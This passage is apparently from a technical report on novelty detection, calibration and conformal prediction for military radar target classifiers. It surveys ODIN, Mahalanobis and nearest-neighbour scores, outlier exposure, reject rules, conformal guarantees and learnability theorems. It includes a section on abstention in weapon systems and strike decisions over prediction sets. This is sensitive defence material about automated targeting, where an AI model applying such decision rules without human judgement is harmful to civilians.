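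On one pair of image collections, ODIN cut the share of novel images accepted as known from 34.7% to 4.3%, but Liang and colleagues had chosen T and ε using 1,000 images from the same novel collection. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that the original procedure repeats this search for every novel collection, and it proposes a search for ε that uses only known images. Liang and colleagues found that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered. Needing novel images for tuning is a more serious problem for a target classifier, since the unknown vehicle may be one that nobody has yet imaged.

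### Scores read from internal features

The features from which the last layer computes its logits contain more detail than the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use them to measure how far an input lies from each known class. The engineer runs the training images through the finished network and computes the mean feature vector μ_c of every class. One covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, records how much the features vary within a class. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

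S(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by its usual variation. Suppose two unrelated features typically vary by 10 and 1, respectively, among images of the same tank. An image 10 units from the tank's mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while an image 10 units away along the second has a squared distance of 100.

The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that Gaussian features would lead to exactly the softmax form that classifiers use. But a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features, since features with other distributions can also feed a softmax layer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a statistical test to the features of trained networks and rejected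 the Gaussian assumption.

The formula alone is also weaker than the method's reputation suggests. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, it detected 55% of novel images while accepting 95% of known ones, whereas ODIN detected 87%. It reached 96% only after they added an ODIN-style pixel shift and combined scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. One practical advantage is that once analysts have identified a new vehicle, the engineer can add it to the classifier by computing one more mean and updating the covariance.

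Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the Gaussian assumption. Sun and colleagues store the features of all training images, each scaled to length 1. For a new input they compute

S(x) = −‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖,

the negative distance from its scaled features z(x) to the k-th closest stored vector, with k = 50 for a ten-class problem. Taking the fiftieth neighbour means that one odd training image cannot make a strange input look familiar. For 50,000 images with 512 features each, the store takes up about 100 megabytes, and a radar classifier trained on 3,000 images would need about 6. Scaling matters, as does training the network to cluster each class tightly. Sun and colleagues found that the distance computed naively from a standard classifier performed poorly.

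With thresholds set to accept 95% of known images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted an average of 29% of novel images across five collections, and the Mahalanobis score accepted 38%. The Mahalanobis score accepted only 9% of house numbers but 84% of scenery, while the nearest-neighbour score accepted 28% of house numbers and 48% of scenery. Testing on house numbers alone would therefore have favoured the Mahalanobis score, even though it accepted far more scenery.

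Both distances measure how unusual the network's features are for this input. A known tank at a steep angle can have unusual features, and a new vehicle can have ordinary ones if the network never learned what sets it apart. Li and colleagues argue that neither unusual features nor uncertainty about the label is the right thing to test for.

### OpenMax, reconstruction and density models

OpenMax gives the classifier an extra output for "unknown" without training on unknown examples. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, average the logits of the correctly classified training images in each class. For each class, they fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances between these images and the mean. The fitted distribution gives the probability that a new image is an outlier for that class. OpenMax then moves a corresponding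 part of the class's logit to the unknown class.

Suppose the logits are (10, 3, 1), the top class is "tank", and, for simplicity, the method revises only that class. If the image has an 80% chance of being an outlier for "tank", the method lowers the tank logit from 10 to 2 and gives the 8 it removed to the unknown class. Softmax over the four values then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.99. If the chance is 10%, the tank logit falls only to 9, and "tank" gets a probability of 0.997.

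The method checks whether the pattern of logits is typical of the predicted class. For a photograph of a shark, the logits for related classes, such as other sharks and whales, should also be high, and the logit for baseballs should be low. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that an unknown class close to a known one, such as another kind of shark, can produce a nearly normal pattern, so they also reject answers with low confidence. They justify using a single mean per class by arguing that a good network's outputs should hardly depend on the view. This assumption is less safe for radar, because a small change in angle can change a vehicle's strongest echoes.

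Reconstruction methods use a separate network, an autoencoder, that compresses each input to a short code and rebuilds the input from it. After training on known data only, it should rebuild familiar inputs well and novel ones badly. The score is the negative average squared difference between the m input values xⱼ and the rebuilt values x̂ⱼ:

S(x) = −(1/m) Σⱼ (x̂ⱼ − xⱼ)².

In *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023) trained an autoencoder on indoor radar recordings of walking people and tested it on fans, toy cars, vacuum cleaners and swinging laundry. They cut each radar image into four patches so that the network would learn local detail. Their best AUROC, 90.7%, came from an energy score computed on the compressed code, without using the reconstructed image.

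A reconstruction score depends on both how familiar an input is and how compressible it is. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild the edges and bright spots of ten vehicles may rebuild an eleventh from the same features. Random speckle, which is common in radar images, is hard to compress and can raise the error on known targets.

Density models try to estimate the probability of the input itself, p(x), and use its logarithm as the score. A high score doesn't guarantee that an input resembles the training data, although p(x) seems closest to what an operator wants to know. In their work on outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues found that an advanced density model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles could rate photographs of house numbers as more probable than those of animals and vehicles. An input can be probable but atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the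 most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet it almost never occurs because there are vastly more mixed sequences. In the same way, a plain radar image with few echoes could receive a high density even though it looks like no vehicle in the training set.

### Training on stand-in outliers

Outlier exposure changes the network itself. Hendrycks and colleagues train a classifier on its usual images together with a large set of unrelated ones, and teach it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for the unrelated images. The loss is

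average over known images of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x′)],

where y is the correct class, n is the number of classes and λ sets how much the outliers count. With three classes, an output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on an outlier adds 3.08 to the second average, whereas equal probabilities add the minimum of 1.10. Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images, having chosen it so that accuracy on known classes hardly changed. After this training, the maximum softmax probability becomes a better novelty score.

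The outliers used in training need not resemble the novel inputs the classifier later receives. A classifier of house numbers, trained with everyday photographs as outliers, learned to flag emojis and street-view letters. But the outliers have to be varied and realistic. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. For radar, Inkawhich reused about 100,000 unlabelled images, 90% of which showed ships, as outliers for a classifier of land vehicles. This improved detection of every kind of novel input tested, though it helped least with unseen vehicles from the same collection.

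Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy, with a loss that penalises known images whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution is equivalent to a detector trained to tell the known images from the outliers. Such a score therefore measures whether an input looks more like the known images or the training outliers. If a new vehicle resembles neither, the training loss does not directly constrain its score.

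### Setting the threshold

The standard procedure for setting the threshold needs only known data. The engineer scores known images that were not used in training and sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass. With 200 such images, the threshold falls between the tenth and eleventh lowest scores. Liu et al. and Sun et al. both set their thresholds this way, and conformal prediction uses the same counting step to give a formal guarantee for known inputs.

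The procedure controls only how often the detector wrongly flags a known input. If two detectors both flag 5% of known vehicles, one might catch 90% of unknown vehicles and the other 10%, and the set-aside images can't show which is better. The 5% is also an estimate, and if it comes from 200 images, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. The false-alarm rate can differ between classes, so that one vehicle accounts for most of the false alarms. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, since a known tank seen from a new angle may score as low as an unknown vehicle.

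Tuning the threshold on examples of unknown targets also causes problems. According to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, the best threshold for radar targets shifts with the number and type of unknown classes, which nobody can know before a battle. Bendale and Boult likewise warn that an absolute threshold is difficult to set because it depends on the unknowns.

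### How many alerts are genuine

Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 inputs, of which 50 are novel. Its detector flags 40 of the 50, and also 5% of the 9,950 known inputs, or about 498. The operator receives about 538 alerts, of which roughly 7% are genuine. In general, if a share r of inputs is novel, and the detector flags a share d of novel inputs and a share f of known ones, the precision of its alerts is

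r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f).

Even if the detector caught all 50 novel inputs, precision would rise only to 9%. For half the alerts to be correct at the original detection rate, false alarms would have to fall from 5% of known inputs to 0.4%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more novel vehicles.

Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain so many novel inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues used one novel input for every five known ones. At that ratio, 76% of the same detector's alerts would be genuine. Precision also changes during a campaign. If the enemy brings in new equipment and a tenth of all vehicles become novel, precision rises to 64% with the same detector. An operator who has learned from hundreds of false alarms to dismiss alerts may keep dismissing them even though most are now genuine.

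### Selective classification and Chow's rule

Abstaining makes sense if the answers that remain are more often right. Selective classification measures this with two numbers: coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. Take the 100 answers in the earlier table on calibration, assume that all of them concerned known inputs, and add 10 vehicles of an unknown class, all labelled with a confidence of 0.95:

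| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage, known only | Error rate, known only | Coverage, with 10 unknown | Error rate, with 10 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100% | 28% | 100% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 24% | 82% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 20% | 55% | 33% |

When all inputs are known, withholding half the answers lowers the error rate from 28% to 20%. With ten unknown vehicles added, it lowers the error rate only from 35% to 33%, because the strictest threshold still accepts all ten.

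Chow's reject rule, which grew out of early work on machines that read printed characters, says where to put the threshold. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost e and an abstention cost a. If the classifier has probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p)·e on average. Answering is therefore cheaper whenever

p > 1 − a/e.

If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 5 for an error, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 0.8. If the penalty for an error is 100, the threshold rises to 0.99. Mistaking a civilian lorry for an enemy truck is far worse than the reverse, so "enemy truck" needs a higher threshold than "civilian lorry".

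The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability that the answer is correct. Suppose the radar now looks down at a steeper angle, and the classifier reports 0.9 but is right only 30% of the time. Because 0.9 exceeds the threshold of 0.8, the classifier answers, with an expected loss of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 instead of the loss of 1 for abstaining. For a vehicle of an unknown class, every answer is wrong and incurs a loss of 5. The highest thresholds are also the hardest to check. Among 100 answers reported at 0.99, an engineer expects one error, while a classifier that is right 97% of the time would make three on average, which is too small a difference to detect reliably.

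A novelty alert should lower p, but only slightly in the earlier example. If 7% of alerts are genuine, a flagged vehicle still has a 93% chance of being known. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of known vehicles at this confidence level, and the flagged ones are no harder to classify than the rest. Its chance of being right is then 0.93 × 0.9, or about 0.84. That is above the threshold of 0.8, so the classifier should still answer. If the penalty for an error is 10, the threshold is 0.9 and the classifier should abstain. In practice, nobody can do this calculation with confidence, because it requires knowing how common novel vehicles are.

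### Abstention in a weapon system

When a photo-sorting program abstains, someone loses a little time. A weapon system that abstains can hold fire, hand the case to a person or seek another view, and the consequences depend on how many seconds remain.

Holding fire on a novel input is the obvious choice when a system is searching for targets and can return later. It may be the most dangerous choice for a ship defending itself against incoming missiles, because a detector should flag a new type of enemy missile as novel. An enemy who knew that a system holds fire on unfamiliar shapes could also attach reflectors to ordinary vehicles to make them look unfamiliar.

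A human reviewer may know things the classifier doesn't, such as where friendly convoys are, but needs time and a working radio link, which jamming can cut. At 30 seconds per alert, reviewing the 538 alerts in the example would take about four and a half hours, with more than four spent on known vehicles. The designer must also decide what the system does if nobody replies in time. If it fires by default, a late reply has the same effect as approval.

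Another view or sensor can resolve an ambiguity in the first image, but collecting the new image takes time. A drone circling a vehicle at a distance of 2 kilometres and a speed of 30 metres per second needs about 35 seconds to change its viewing angle by 30 degrees. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers more than 10 kilometres in that time. The drone may also expose itself or lose the target. A second classifier trained on the same ten vehicle types still could not name an eleventh, although the new image might help a person recognise it.

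Time pressure also distorts Chow's rule. If the danger of waiting raises the penalty for abstaining from 1 to 4, while the penalty for an error stays at 5, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.2, and the system should act on answers it estimates have as little as a 20% chance of being right. A commander can set a minimum threshold, but then accepts the losses that come with waiting. A missile in its last seconds of flight, with no link to an operator and no time for a second look, can only strike or break off, and its designers have to make that choice before launch.

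## What mathematical proofs guarantee and rule out

A proof about a detector can cover vehicles missing from the test data, as long as the proof's assumptions hold for them. The best-known guarantees come from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. It replaces the classifier's single answer with a prediction set, a list of candidate classes built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

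### Split conformal prediction

The split version leaves the trained classifier as it is and uses labelled images that played no part in training, the calibration cases. It takes four steps:

1. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.10.
2. Give each of the n calibration cases a score that is high when the classifier fits the true class badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.
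3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, score every class as if it were the true one, and list each class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85, so the set lists every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.80 for tank, 0.17 for truck and 0.03 for personnel carrier gives the set {tank, truck}. An image with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for the same classes gives {tank}.

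The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this assumption. If no two scores tie, the new case's score for its true class is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The set includes the true class when this score is no higher than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the score's rank is 90 or less, because at most 89 calibration scores then lie below it. The set therefore contains the true class with probability 90/100. For any number n of calibration cases, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a coverage rate of at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

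This argument does not depend on the classifier's quality. A useless network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.10 scores 0.90 on every case, so every set lists all ten classes. The number of calibration cases limits the rates an engineer can choose. A 90% rate requires at least 9 cases, 99% at least 99, and 99.9% at least 999. With fewer, k exceeds n, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the method must list every class. Data collection can also easily break exchangeability. For example, ninety-nine images of one tank from one flight are not exchangeable with an image of another tank from another flight.

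A commander could act on a prediction set by choosing the action whose worst result over the listed classes is best. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that this rule is optimal for a cautious decision maker who knows only that the sets meet their coverage rate. Suppose striking a tank scores 1 and striking a civilian truck scores −100, while holding fire scores −1 if the vehicle is a tank and 0 if it is a truck. For the set {tank, truck}, the commander holds fire, because its worst score is −1 and the worst score for striking is −100. For {tank}, he strikes. This rule needs only the coverage rate, whereas Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities because it minimises the average loss. But at a 10% error rate, one set in ten omits the true class, and some of those sets may list only "tank" for a civilian truck.

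### An average over cases

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With one set of 99 cases, the threshold may be a little too low or too high, and the true coverage usually lies between about 83% and 95%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over new cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients. The forecasts could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%. Likewise, if a rare missile launcher makes up 5% of the vehicles in a region, a classifier with 90% coverage could leave the right class off the list for every launcher.

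An operator would prefer a 90% guarantee for the image in front of him. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. For numerical forecasts, any method that provides it for every possible distribution must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because, when measurements are continuous, the calibration set almost certainly contains no case with exactly the new input, and without a smoothness assumption, the outcome at that input could differ from the outcomes at all of its neighbours. The same argument applies to class labels. If there are ten classes, any of them could be the right one for this exact image, so the method must list each class at least 90% of the time, and the average list must have at least nine classes.

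Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fell in a single group of that size, they would affect only 5% of it. This makes the intervals much wider, but the paper proves that no method can do substantially better.

Engineers can get guarantees for groups that they fix in advance. Calibrating each vehicle class separately gives every class its own 90% guarantee. The guarantee still holds if the mix of vehicles changes, such as when an armoured unit arrives, as long as each class still looks the same. But every group needs its own calibration cases. Ten vehicle types seen from twelve 30-degree sectors make 120 groups, which at 99 cases each require almost 12,000 labelled images. This is about four times the 3,000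 in the earlier example of a radar training set.

### Coverage under changed conditions

When the radar looks down at a new angle, new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much coverage this can cost. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If all cases are independent, the standard method loses at most

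2 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1),

where dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of calibration case i and that of the new case. If all 99 distances are 0.03, coverage falls by at most 5.9 percentage points, from 90% to 84%. If they are 0.5, the possible loss is 99 points and the guarantee is empty. A tighter version of the bound compares only the scores, so a change that leaves the scores alone costs nothing.

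Engineers rarely know these distances, because measuring them requires labelled cases from the new conditions. Without further assumptions, they also cannot tell in advance whether coverage will fall or rise. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new distribution that bears no resemblance to the old one. They leave open whether a method could detect from the data that its own coverage has probably failed.

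One remedy gives recent calibration cases more weight. Suppose each case counts 1% less than the one after it, and conditions changed abruptly k cases ago. The loss of coverage is then at most 0.99 to the power of k, which is 37 points when k is 100 and 5 points when k is 300. Barber and colleagues simulated numerical forecasting with two abrupt changes and a target of 90%. The standard method covered 83.5% of cases and the weighted one 88.4%. When the forecasting model itself also favoured recent data, coverage was 90.6%. All of this depends on a steady supply of newly labelled cases. An army that learns what it hit only days after a strike, if at all, would take a long time to collect 300 such cases.

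#### Weighting by the ratio of new to old

Tibshirani and colleagues correct for changed conditions without new labels. Their method, weighted conformal prediction, gives each calibration case a weight

w(x) = (probability density of x under the new conditions) / (probability density of x under the old conditions).

Suppose 80% of the old images came from a shallow angle and 20% from a steep one, and the shares are reversed in the new campaign. Each shallow image then has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each steep image has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The threshold becomes the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, so the steep images largely determine it. This correction makes the threshold less precise. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of cases is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 80 shallow and 20 steep images, that is 100²/325,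 or about 31 cases instead of 100.

The new image's own weight also enters the total, attached to an infinite score. If it makes up more than 10% of the total, the threshold becomes infinite and the prediction set includes every class. This is sensible for an image taken from an angle that the calibration set barely covers.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases before an artificial shift in the inputs and 82.2% after it. Using the true weights brought coverage back to 90.8%. Coverage was 91.0% when the weights were estimated from unlabelled data by a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones.

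Each input in that experiment had only five numbers, and estimating a density ratio for whole radar images would be much harder. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way around this when a simple recorded variable accounts for the whole change. A radar records its depression angle, so the engineer could compute the ratio from the angles alone, provided that images taken at a given angle look as they did before. This would not work for new enemy camouflage, because no one records it in the same way.

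The method also fails if the new conditions include inputs that were impossible under the old ones, because the ratio then has zero in its denominator. For example, if the calibration set has no images taken from steep angles, reweighting it cannot show how a tank looks from there. The method further assumes that the correct label for a given image does not change. That assumption breaks when the enemy deploys inflatable decoys, since an image that used to mean "tank" may now show a decoy.

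*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that the standard weighted method assumes that the new distribution is fixed in advance and cannot react to the data. An enemy who studies which vehicles the classifier recognises and repaints the others violates that assumption. *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) gives a more general weighted procedure, valid for any joint distribution of the old and new cases, exchangeable or not. But the procedure starts from the joint density of all the cases, and a commander would need a good model of the enemy's behaviour to write that down.

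### Unknown classes and the conformal novelty test

If a vehicle belongs to no trained class, its true label is not among the candidates, so no prediction set can contain it. Coverage for such vehicles is zero whatever error rate is chosen. If 5% of the vehicles in a region are of unknown classes, 90% coverage of the known ones gives 85.5% coverage overall.

An operator can't always recognise an unknown vehicle by an unusual prediction set. With the earlier threshold of 0.85, an unknown vehicle that receives a probability of 0.10 for each of ten classes produces an empty set, but one that receives 0.98 for "tank" produces {tank}, as a clear image of a real tank would.

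Conformal methods can also test for novelty directly. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from any novelty score s(x) that is low for unfamiliar inputs. They compare the new input with n calibration images of known classes:

p = (1 + number of calibration images that score s(x) or lower) / (n + 1).

With 99 calibration images, p is 0.05 or less if at most four of them score no higher than the new input. As before, a known input is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest five. Flagging every input with p ≤ 0.05 therefore raises false alarms on at most 5% of known inputs, whatever novelty score is used.

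Like any threshold set only on known inputs, the test does not limit the share of novel inputs that pass as known. If the novelty score is a random number unrelated to the image, the test still meets its 5% limit on false alarms but misses 95% of novel vehicles. A p-value of 0.02 means that at most 2% of known vehicles would get a p-value that low, not that the vehicle has a 2% chance of being known.

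Bates and colleagues stress that the limit on false alarms, like the coverage rate, holds only on average over calibration sets. They construct stricter p-values whose limit holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but tests that use them detect fewer novel inputs.

#### Limiting the share of false alerts

An operator may care more about what share of alerts are genuine than about the false-alarm rate. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the average share of false alerts when it uses conformal p-values. For 10,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.1 × k/10,000, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

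The earlier example had 10,000 inputs, 50 of them novel. With 99 calibration images, no p-value can be lower than 0.01, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 1,000 inputs reach that minimum. Only about 100 known inputs and at most 50 novel ones would reach it, so the procedure stays within its limit by giving no alerts. To flag 40 inputs, it needs their p-values to be 0.0004 or less. That requires at least 2,499 calibration images and a novelty score that ranks the flagged vehicles below nearly all of those images. The procedure also works on a whole batch, while an operator may have to decide about one vehicle at a time.

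The limit applies to the average over many batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of false alerts in a single batch.

Pooling many p-values could also show that a whole stream of images has changed, even if no single image stands out. Fisher's test, a textbook method for combining p-values, assumes they are independent, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration images. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three new inputs for every calibration image, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. They also show how to correct the test for this dependence.

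#### Limiting missed detections

Conformal methods can limit misses if the engineer has examples of what the alarm must catch. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built an alarm that warns a test pilot a quarter of a second before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. They simulated flights with randomly varied aircraft properties until they had 50 unsafe ones, then set the alarm's threshold by ranking those 50. In tests on new simulated flights, the alarm's miss rate stayed below the chosen limit.

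The limit holds because the next unsafe flight is exchangeable with the 50 simulated ones. A similar limit for a target classifier would require a sample of unknown vehicles that is exchangeable with the ones an enemy will field. Intelligence analysts may have images of some of those vehicles, but then the engineer could also train the classifier on them.

### Confidence far from the training data

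Other proofs show what certain classifiers cannot do. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) analyse networks built from ReLU units and similar parts. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Hein and colleagues show that if an input x is multiplied by a growing number t, the scaled input tx eventually stays in a single linear region, where each logit changes by a fixed amount per unit of t. For example, two logits 0.3t + 1 and 0.1t + 3 are equal at t = 10. At t = 20 they are 7 and 5, so the top class has confidence 0.88. At t = 50 they are 16 and 8, and the confidence is 0.9997. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes, which hardly ever happens in a trained network, confidence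 approaches 100% in almost every direction.

Temperature scaling does not stop a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 100% far from the training data, because it only divides the growing gap between logits by a constant. Abstaining at low confidence does not help either, because the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 100%. The cause is the network's form. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks instead give every class nearly equal probability far from the training data, because their logits depend on the distance to stored training points and fade to zero far from all of them.

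The theorem concerns inputs whose values can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range. Raw radar echoes vary far more in strength, so the result is more relevant to a classifier that receives them unscaled. If engineers first rescale every radar image to a fixed range, the theorem does not apply directly to those images either.

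*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network's output and proves that confidence in the trained classes then cannot become arbitrarily high far from the data. In a ReLU network, the extra class dominates the others once an input is far enough from the data. Like the Laplace approximation, this method helps little with unknown vehicles that resemble known ones.

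### When novelty detection is learnable

The result on ReLU networks does not rule out a better design. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether any algorithm could learn to detect novelty from known examples alone. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm's error rate approaches the best possible one as its training data grow, for every combination of known and novel objects under consideration.

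If every combination of known and unknown data is allowed, out-of-distribution detection is provably not learnable, because the two can overlap. Suppose a fifth of a known truck's images look the same as images of an unknown lorry. The detector should accept these shared images if such lorries make up 1% of the vehicles in the region, but reject them if they make up 90%. The training data contain only known vehicles, so the detector cannot learn from them how common the lorries are or which images they share with the truck.

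Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection can remain unlearnable even if no image could come from both a known and an unknown class. This holds for families of detectors of limited flexibility, including ordinary neural networks of a fixed size. For fully connected networks in this setting, they show that the task is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but the number of possible 64-by-64-pixel images with 256 brightness levels has more than 9,000 digits. Their results are more encouraging for unknown objects that differ clearly from the known ones in both class and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works universally.

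Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory has been too pessimistic, partly because they use a looser definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require a number of training examples that suffices in every situation. Garov and Chaudhuri also count a task as learnable if an algorithm always succeeds with enough examples, even if nobody can say beforehand how many it will need.

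Under the looser definition, a lack of overlap is still not enough, however flexible the detector. For example, known inputs might fall anywhere on a line except at one point, where every novel input falls. No sample of known inputs reveals where that point is. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share a of inputs is novel, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below a(1 − a) in every situation. With 10% novel inputs, this limit is 9%, and a detector that accepts every input as known has an error rate of 10%.

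Further assumptions make the task learnable. In the table, the last column is a judgement about war, which neither paper discusses:

| Assumption | Learnable? | Would a battlefield meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap between known and unknown images | No | Not for close variants of a known vehicle |
| A gap of known size between them | Yes | For plainly different objects |
| No overlap, and probabilities that change smoothly at a known rate | Yes | Doubtful |
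| No overlap, and known images that fill a convex region with a continuous density | Yes, but the number of examples has no limit in advance | Unlikely |

If there is a gap or the probabilities are smooth, a fixed number of examples is enough, provided the known images also lie within a region of known size. They do when the sensor has a limited range of output values.

Under the gap condition, every unknown image lies more than a distance τ from every possible known image. A detector that accepts an input only when it lies within τ of some training image therefore never accepts an unknown vehicle. To avoid rejecting known vehicles, however, the training images must cover every way a known vehicle can appear. If viewing angle, depression angle, turret position, camouflage and ground each need ten settings, covering every combination takes 100,000 images per vehicle.

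The engineer also needs to know τ, which depends on vehicles he has not seen. Far OOD objects probably leave a wide gap, but a new variant of a known tank may leave none. Distance between raw images is a poor guide, because two views of one tank from different angles can differ more than a tank and a lorry seen from the same angle. Garov and Chaudhuri note that the gap may appear instead in the features of a suitably trained network. The network must then have learned features that separate known vehicles from ones it was never shown.

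Smoothness means that the probability of an image cannot change abruptly between similar images. Sensor noise makes this plausible by blurring sharp differences, but it can also make images of two similar vehicles overlap, which the other half of the assumption rules out. Convexity requires that a blend of any two known images could also be a known image, but averaging a front view and a side view of a tank does not produce a view of any tank.

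Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, and because they may present average cases, while the theorems cover the worst case. That is a reasonable defence for a program that sorts photographs, since nobody arranges the photographs to defeat it. It is weaker for a target classifier, because an enemy who wants a new launcher to pass for a known truck can keep improving the disguise until the two look the same.

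## Benchmark experiments on ordinary images

Proofs don't establish how well a detector works on data that wasn't designed to defeat it, so researchers have to test that in experiments. They have compared the methods most fully on photographs, because the collections are large, labelled and free to download. They often use ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. In some experiments, they distort the photographs and check whether the classifier's confidence falls as much as its accuracy. In others, they add photographs of classes the classifier wasn't trained on and check whether a novelty score identifies them.

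### Calibration on distorted photographs

The first large comparison under distribution shift dates from 2019. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on clean photographs, then applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, to the test images at five strengths each. This gave 80 distorted versions of each test set. Every distorted image kept its correct label, so the experiment concerns changed conditions and not unknown classes. The table gives the ECE on the median version and at the upper quartile, the value that a quarter of the versions exceeded:

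| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, unadjusted | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

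Calibration worsened with stronger distortion for every method, but it worsened least for the ensembles. On ImageNet, the ensemble's upper quartile of 5.3% was lower than the unadjusted network's lower quartile of 5.7%. Ensembles continued to improve as they grew to 50 networks, though five networks gave most of the gain.

Temperature scaling worked well only under conditions close to those it was fitted on. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, its ECE was 2.2%, better than the ensemble's 3.1%, but at the upper quartile its ECE was 18.0% and the ensemble's was 11.0%. The temperature corrects the overconfidence that the network shows on clean images, and distortion adds more overconfidence. On a separate task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse. After a random change to the input categories, its median ECE was 11.3%, while the unadjusted network's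 was 9.7%. The ensemble, at 10.0%, was no better than the unadjusted network.

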